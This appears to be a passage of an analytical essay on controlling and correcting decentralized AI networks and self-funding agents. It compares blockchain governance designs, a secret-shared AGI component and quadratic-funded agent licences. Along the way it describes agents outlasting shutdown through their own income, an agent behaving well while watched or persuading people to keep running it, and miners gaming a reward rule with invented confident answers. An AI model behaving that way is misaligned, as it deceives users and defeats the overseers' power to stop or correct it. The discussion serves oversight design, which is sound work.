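The agent also needs income. Its customers and the exchanges that list its token can still cut off its money, even if its makers can't. Hu and Rong argue that cutting off funds no longer works when an agent pays for itself, but such an agent can still run out of money if buyers lose interest. Suppose it has $300, earns $12 a day from its token and spends $10 a day on computing. If its income falls by 90 per cent, it loses $8.80 a day and runs out of money after 34 days. An agent with large savings could last for years.

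These dependencies offer several ways to stop an agent but few ways to correct it. For example, sanctions drove most users away from Tornado Cash, but its contracts worked exactly as before for those who stayed.

### Building limits into the infrastructure

Arbel and colleagues, whom Hu and Rong discuss, propose to address the accountability gap with an "Algorithmic Corporation", a company that people own and AI systems operate. Victims could then sue the company, but its owners might still be unable to stop the systems.

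Hu and Rong therefore want to put limits into the infrastructure that agents use. They compare this to a barrier down the middle of a road, which works whether or not drivers know the traffic laws. Their early examples are two draft standards for Ethereum. ERC-8004 would create public registers of agents' identities and reputations, and unregistered agents could not build a reputation in them or be found through them. ERC-8183 would hold a customer's payment until an evaluator confirmed that the agent had done the job.

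Hu and Rong acknowledge that both standards apply only to agents that use them. The payment rule also depends on the evaluator, who could approve jobs without checking them, much as Bittensor's score-copying validators did.

Limits of this kind also have to be in place before an agent starts, when people know least about how it will go wrong. If the limits themselves cannot be changed, a mistake in them creates a new incapacitation gap that affects every agent on the network.

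Hu and Rong set four conditions for using this kind of power. Bittensor's switch for stopping a subnet's emission is a real example to test them on.

| Condition | Meaning | Bittensor's emission switch |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | The power has proper authorization | Participants did not vote on it |
| Contestability | People can challenge and revise decisions | They can object, but only the keyholders can reverse a decision |
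| Transparency | People can understand the rules and their trade-offs | Steeves announced four grounds for using it |
| Non-domination | Nobody can use the power arbitrarily | The keyholders decide when the grounds apply |

The switch partly meets the transparency condition but does not meet the others. Hu and Rong suggest making decisions contestable through upgrade procedures, expiry dates and the option of splitting off under different rules.

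The main objection to Hu and Rong's proposal is that it gives power to whoever builds the infrastructure. They accept this, naming hardware makers, blockchain communities, software maintainers and certification bodies, and concede that these groups are often less accountable to the public than the regulators they would replace. A chip maker that could block fraudulent agents could also block a competitor's. Agents might also move to infrastructure with weaker limits, as Bitcoin miners moved abroad after China banned mining in 2021.

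Hu and Rong reply that infrastructure builders are few and easier to find than anonymous agents. The Tornado Cash evidence supports this only in part. Liberty Street Economics found that the firms that assemble Ethereum's blocks changed their treatment of Tornado Cash as the law changed, but the large validators who choose between those blocks did not. The reply also weakens Hu and Rong's original claim. If governments can regulate the makers of chips and blockchain software, ordinary regulation still works if it targets those companies instead of the agents.

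### A network that is hard to copy

Ben Goertzel, the founder of SingularityNET, wants an open network for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 2*, he argues that this is safer than leaving AGI to a company or government, but worries that someone could copy part of the network and replace its beneficial goals with harmful ones.

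His solution is to make the most dangerous abilities impossible to carry away. If θ is the level of ability at which a separate copy could contribute to a catastrophe, the design should satisfy

ability of any part that someone could steal < θ < ability of the whole network.

In Goertzel's design, most of the software would stay public. The network would protect only the component that chooses the next step in important reasoning, by splitting it into secret shares held on many machines. For example, the shares 4, 8 and 5 add up to 17, and the last digit, 7, is the secret. Somebody with only the 4 and the 8 learns nothing about the secret, because the missing share could make the last digit anything. A large enough authorised group of machines would calculate the next step together, and no machine would ever hold the whole component.

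Goertzel had this idea only about a week before writing the post and had just started on the mathematics. He claims that the protection need not make the system much less capable, because there are many ways to be intelligent and the network could use one that is hard to copy. This is true only if some way that works nearly as well as the best is also hard to copy, which he has not proved. He admits that an attacker could train an imitation on the network's answers, and that one carelessly handled log file could expose the secret. The network would also lack full protection early on, and even a mature one could do harm if an authorised group asked it to.

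Like Long's unextractable models, the design would make correction easier, because people who rejected a new objective couldn't run the old one on their own. But critics would find it harder to spot a fault in a component that nobody can read, although Goertzel proposes audits and human review.

The size of the authorised group also creates a problem. Suppose 100 people each run one machine, and changing the protected component takes as many machines as using it does.

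| Machines needed to use, steal or change the component | Machines that can stop it by refusing |
|---|---|
| 51 | 50 |
| 67 | 34 |
| 90 | 11 |

A high requirement makes theft harder and stopping easier, so it would reduce the No-Off Problem for the protected abilities. It also makes correction harder. If the requirement is 90 of 100 owners and 11 like the old objective, those 11 can block any change to it. The other 89 can still stop the component by refusing to run it.

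They can't take a corrected version elsewhere either, because 89 shares are not enough to rebuild the component. Goertzel's design would stop honest critics, as well as thieves, from leaving with a copy, as Steem's dissenters did when they created Hive. He acknowledges that the design would still need good human governance.

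## Which designs keep a network correctable but hard to capture?

Every procedure for changing rules involves a conflict between making a network easy to correct and making it hard to capture, and Goertzel's protected component is an extreme case. Requiring more people to agree to a change makes it harder for a hostile group to pass one, but also harder for people with a sound correction. A network that can change its reward rules within hours can quickly repair a bad rule, but it can lose a good one just as fast.

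A theft in April 2026 tested both a fast procedure and a slow one. Attackers took $292 million from Kelp DAO, a service for staking ether, and moved part of it to the Arbitrum network, where a council of 12 people froze it within days. The theft also endangered the lending service Aave, which sets its risk limits by vote. In a comment on the council's announcement, Robby Greenfield wrote that Aave's voters could not adjust the limits in time, with about $8 billion exposed. But he also pointed out that Arbitrum's speed depends on letting nine people change the basic rules of a chain that holds billions.

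### Pausing and rewriting

Arbitrum processes transactions more cheaply than Ethereum and records the results there. Holders of its ARB token elect the Security Council, and any nine members can replace Arbitrum's core contracts without a vote. Arbitrum Security Council's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) explains how members used this power to freeze ether stolen in the Kelp DAO exploit. They added a function to a core contract that let them send a transaction in the thief's name, moved 30,766 ether to a holding address, and then restored the original contract. According to The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026), only a further decision through Arbitrum's governance would move the ether again.

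This arrangement is meant to separate the power to stop a payment from the power to decide who gets the money. However, the council stopped the thief by rewriting a contract, and it could presumably use the same method to move anyone's money, including the frozen ether. The software does not restrict what nine members can install, so Greenfield's description of the council's authority as "effectively unlimited" is more accurate than that of a commenter who praised it as narrow.

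A network can separate the power to pause contracts more strictly from the power to change them. Lido's emergency committee has a single-use switch that can pause certain contracts for a limited time but doesn't let the committee change their code.

The Arbitrum council acted more narrowly on 2 October, out of concern about AI-assisted attacks. It blocked new contracts that use Stylus, a system for writing contracts in additional programming languages, but left existing ones running (채, 2026, *아비트럼, AI 공격 우려에 스타일러스 신규 활성화 차단…기존 계약은 그대로 작동*). An AI network could similarly refuse new models while old ones kept working. This would limit the spread of a fault with little disruption to honest participants, but it wouldn't stop a reward rule that was already paying for the wrong answers.

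Later that month, after a theft from the exchange Binance, the council froze another 8,426 ether and 74.6 million ARB. Binance had to ask token holders to release them. 蕃新聞's *幣安提案Arbitrum DAO 取回遭凍結8,426枚ETH與ARB* (2026) lists a week of discussion, a week-long opinion poll, a two-week vote and about 18 days before execution. Binance expected this to take about 49 days in total. In December, CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026) reported 160.6 million ARB in favour, slightly above the 150 million quorum. Anyone whose money the council froze by mistake could face the same wait, and might not get it back if too few people voted.

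### A delay with a veto

On the NEAR blockchain, a security council reviews changes after token holders approve them. Holders lock their tokens to receive votes, called veNEAR, in a system named House of Stake. Hack Humanity's *NEAR House of Stake Proposals and Voting Procedures* (2026), a January draft, sets out at least seven days of comment, up to seven days with a screening committee, a 14-day vote and a 14-day council review. The council can veto or suspend the change during its review. If it does neither, the directors of a foundation decide whether to carry the change out. The process takes about six weeks, plus the time the directors take to decide.

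The quorum is only 1,000 veNEAR, worth a few thousand dollars at November's token price if each vote represents about one token. Low turnout is therefore unlikely to block a correction, but an attacker could also meet the quorum cheaply. When few people vote, blocking hostile proposals depends on the screening committee and the veto.

Holders have much less power over the council. To overrule one of its emergency actions, they need a simple majority in a vote that includes 75 per cent of all circulating veNEAR, which would be almost impossible at the usual DAO turnouts. The draft also lets NEAR's foundations or its head of governance appoint members of governance bodies and remove them for cause. Someone who wanted to capture the veto might therefore do better to influence those who make appointments than to buy votes.

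NEAR's November plan to lower its cap on new tokens won 99.96 per cent support, according to EconoTimes' *NEAR House of Stake Voters Back Proposed Issuance Cut to 1.6%* (2026), but the council and the validators still had to act on it. A year earlier, NEAR had made a larger cut, halving issuance through a software upgrade announced in NEAR One's *Enhancing NEAR Tokenomics* (2025). *HSP-002*, a plan to support smaller validators after that cut, noted that it had bypassed the House of Stake proposal process.

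In July 2026, NEAR holders voted to end a rebate for developers. The Defiant's *NEAR governance votes to scrap developer gas rebate* reported that co-founder Illia Polosukhin called the vote "a great test" of the holders' authority over economic settings. The 2025 cut shows why such a test was needed, since a council's veto protects a rule only if nobody can change it another way.

### Several bodies that must agree

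Cardano, another blockchain, divides approval among three groups. Delegates vote with the stake of token holders, pool operators vote with the stake in their block-producing pools, and a Constitutional Committee judges whether proposals comply with Cardano's constitution. The type of proposal determines which groups vote.

In the late summer of 2026, Cardano's pool operators voted on a bundle of changes that would have cut the minimum pool fee to 75 ada, the network's token. DRepTalk's *Cardano Governance Review* records that the bundle expired with the support of only 34.5 per cent of pool stake. Five days later, a participant named Cerkoryn submitted the fee cut separately, as a type of proposal that pools can't vote on.

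If the old fee was too high, this kept the people who earned it from blocking a correction. But a hostile proposer could use the same tactic to avoid the group most likely to object. An AI network that gave miners a vote on its software but not on its reward settings would have to decide whether a new scoring model counted as software or as a reward setting.

Requiring several groups to approve each change can greatly improve a network's judgement if the groups judge independently. Suppose each group approves 90 per cent of sound corrections and 20 per cent of hostile proposals. If three groups must agree, sound corrections pass 0.9³ = 72.9 per cent of the time and hostile proposals 0.2³ = 0.8 per cent. Compared with a single group, the network passes 19 per cent fewer sound corrections and 96 per cent fewer hostile proposals. But if all three groups follow the same adviser, the rates stay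 at 90 and 20 per cent.

Cardano's committee shows some independence. Two members voted against a budget process framework that 68.4 per cent of delegates' voting power supported. But the wallet Yoroi and the company EMURGO, both delegates, voted identically on all nineteen spending requests decided in July.

Near misses are common under high thresholds. A spending request from the developer HLabs got 66.77 per cent when it needed 67, so HLabs split it in two and tried again. Allowing repeated attempts gives good proposals another chance, but it also lets hostile proposers keep trying until voters are tired or inattentive.

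### Rules that lapse

If a rule has an expiry date, its supporters have to win another vote to keep it. Cardano limits how much its treasury can pay out over a fixed period. When a limit of 350 million ada expired in February 2026, voters replaced it with one of the same size for about 500 days. A proposal for 300 million then failed because some opponents thought it too low and others thought it too high. In August, delegates raised the limit to 500 million to make room for a single payment of 120 million, which they approved about ten days later. Because of the limit, the payment's supporters had to win two votes instead of one.

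Expiry can also remove something the network needs. Four seats on Cardano's committee expired in September. According to DRepTalk's *Update Constitutional Committee 2026*, a term could last at most 146 epochs, or about two years, although members could be re-elected, and the proposal gave the new terms a fixed end date. If the new terms had started even one five-day epoch earlier, they would have been too long and the software would have rejected them. The renewal could therefore take effect only in the last epoch of the proposal's life, which was also the last epoch of the old terms. It succeeded, but a failure would have left no time for a second attempt before the seats lapsed.

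What happens after an AI network's reward rule expires matters as much as when it expires. If payments stopped, honest and dishonest miners would both suffer and press for a quick renewal. Ethereum's developers postponed the difficulty bomb six times for a similar reason. A safer design would replace the expired rule with a simple fallback that people could tolerate for a few months.

### The case for rules that nobody can change

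The most reliable way to prevent capture is to give no one a power worth capturing. For example, an attacker who captured Tornado Cash's voting system still could not alter the contracts that handled users' payments.

People can also put pressure on anyone who has the power to make changes. ForkLog's *Arbitrum freezes 30,766 ETH amid probe into Kelp hack* (2026) reported that Arbitrum's council acted in April with input from law enforcement. In November, Binance offered the council's members unlimited cover against legal claims if the holders released its money. Both requests may have been reasonable, but nobody could make such a request of a contract without a council. Fixed rules also help people plan, because a miner who buys expensive equipment can be sure that next month's vote won't make it worthless.

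A system with fixed rules can still be corrected by replacing it. Uniswap, an exchange on Ethereum, has released several versions of its core trading contracts, and users decide when to move to a new one. The old versions keep working, so users can reject or leave a bad new version, but those who stay on an old version don't get the protections of a better one.

This is a strong case for rules whose purpose people can state completely in advance, such as the rule that only an owner can spend their tokens. It is much weaker for a rule that rewards AI work, because such a rule only estimates quality and miners learn to exploit its errors. It is likely to get worse if nobody can revise it. Even Bitcoin's supply limit needed a repair in 2010. A network could instead permanently limit its rule-makers' powers, for example by making it impossible for a council with a pause switch to move tokens,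 and leave the scoring rule open to revision.

### Paying to authorize or halt an agent

Most of these designs give votes to people who own tokens or run the network, although a bad objective may harm others. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes letting the people whom an AI agent affects decide whether it gets computing power. They pay into one fund if they want it to run and another if they want it stopped. So far the proposal is a mathematical model.

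The model uses quadratic funding, which takes the square root of each contribution, adds the roots, and squares the total:

*S* = (√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + …)².

If five supporters pay 4 each, their combined support is (5 × 2)² = 100. If a single objector pays 36, the opposition is 6² = 36. The supporters win although they paid only 20 in total, because the formula gives more weight to broad support than to large contributions.

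The agent needs a minimum level of support and a lead over the objectors to start, but a smaller lead is enough for it to continue. Suppose it needs a lead of 50 to start and 20 to continue. If support is 100 and opposition is 36, the lead is 64 and the agent starts. If a second objector pays 9 in the next period, opposition rises to (√36 + √9)² = 81. The lead falls to 19, so the agent stops.

The result is a signed licence with a computing budget and an expiry date. The agent's chips check the licence and stop when it runs out, unless people renew it. A separate safety limit caps the budget no matter how popular the agent is. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that whoever holds the key for signing licences has the real authority, so the design still needs a trustworthy keyholder.

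They prove that contributors, whatever amount they give, do best to put all of it on the side they prefer, provided that supporters don't stake too much. Under further conditions, contributing early is at least as good as waiting. Their main result is that the agent will run exactly when its potential support, calculated with the quadratic formula, meets the minimum and exceeds the potential opposition by the required lead. This result assumes that everyone knows what the agent is worth to everyone else, that people will pay up to that value, and that no group could do better by acting together. These assumptions would rarely hold for real voters.

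Even if they did, the result could be bad. Suppose the contributions in the example equal what the agent is worth to each person. The agent then benefits the supporters by 20 and harms the objector by 36, but it still runs. Chandra and colleagues present this as broad support prevailing over wealth, although the objector may be the person the agent hurts most. The company that deploys the agent must post a bond to compensate objectors for confirmed harm, which helps only if someone can confirm the harm. Under the model's payoffs, objectors who lose also forfeit their contributions, which could discourage people who are unsure of winning from objecting.

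The formula also depends on knowing that each contributor is a different person. If the objector used four identities and paid 9 from each, the opposition would be (4 × 3)² = 144 and the agent would stop. Splitting a contribution equally among *k* identities multiplies its effect by *k*, and supporters could cheat this way too. Chandra and colleagues assume that some outside system prevents this, but a network where anyone can create wallets for free would have no such protection.

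They regard manipulation by the agent as the main unsolved problem. An agent could win computing power in a vote by behaving well while people are watching, or by persuading them to support it. They recommend the design only where harm is reversible, the affected community is easy to identify, and someone can check the results.

### One fault under four designs

A hypothetical network pays miners 3,000 tokens a day for answers that users rate highly. Researchers find that miners earn most by inventing confident answers when they don't know the truth. A sound correction would have independent experts check a random sample of answers. A firm with 30 per cent of the stake makes a hostile proposal with almost the same description, but its own staff would check the answers and favour its own miners.

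| Design | Who must act | Time needed | Error it risks most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council that can rewrite the rules, as on Arbitrum | 9 of 12 members | Hours or days | Installing the hostile rule |
| Vote, then a delay with a veto, as in NEAR's draft | Screeners, voters, council, directors, validators | About 6 weeks, plus adoption | Blocking the correction, or leaving the fault in place too long |
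| Three bodies, as on Cardano | Delegates, operators and a committee | Up to 30 days to vote, plus any upgrade | Rejecting the correction |
| Fixed rule, with a new version alongside | Developers, then each miner and customer | No limit | Keeping the fault for everyone who stays |

The council could install the correction by the next day, but it could install the firm's version just as quickly if nine members misread the proposal or had reason to favour the firm. Under NEAR's design, the firm might win the vote because few others took part. The outcome would then depend on whether the screeners or the council noticed who would do the checking.

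If there were three bodies, the firm would have to deceive or control all of them. But if the operators earned money from the invented answers, they could block the correction, and supporters of the correction would have to look for a way to bypass them, as Cerkoryn did. Under a fixed rule, both proposals would become new versions that compete for users, and customers who can't tell an invented answer from a true one might choose the wrong version.

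During a six-week procedure, the network would pay out 126,000 tokens under the faulty rule. If a council could pause payments after two days, the network would pay out only 6,000, but honest miners would lose their income too. A 14-day pause would end four weeks before the correction could take effect, whereas a pause that the council could renew forever would let it withhold payments until the network met its demands. For this fault, the best combination is probably a single pause of about two months that ends automatically, while at least two independent bodies decide on the new rule. Bittensor's planned system has a delay and a veto, but its reviewers could not propose the correction themselves.

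Resourced Authority would let people harmed by the answers pay to stop the system, but many of them wouldn't know that it had deceived them. An agent that deceives its users is also well placed to win their support.

No procedure can make people agree that the objective is wrong. Everyone could see that the Kelp money was stolen, but miners in this network could point out that customers like confident answers and rate them highly, and some customers might agree. The voting rules determine whose opinion prevails, and a majority that profits from the fault can be sincerely mistaken about it. Chandra and colleagues leave the agent's objective to its developers and leave it to auditors or something like a court to judge harm.

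The designs also lack a test of whether behaviour has changed. A blockchain can confirm that the new payment rule is running, but miners may learn to recognise the experts' questions and answer only those honestly. The network would need people whose pay doesn't depend on the results to ask hidden test questions with known answers before and after the change. The samples would have to be large, because chance alone could easily explain a fall in invented answers from 60 in 500 to 45 in another 500.
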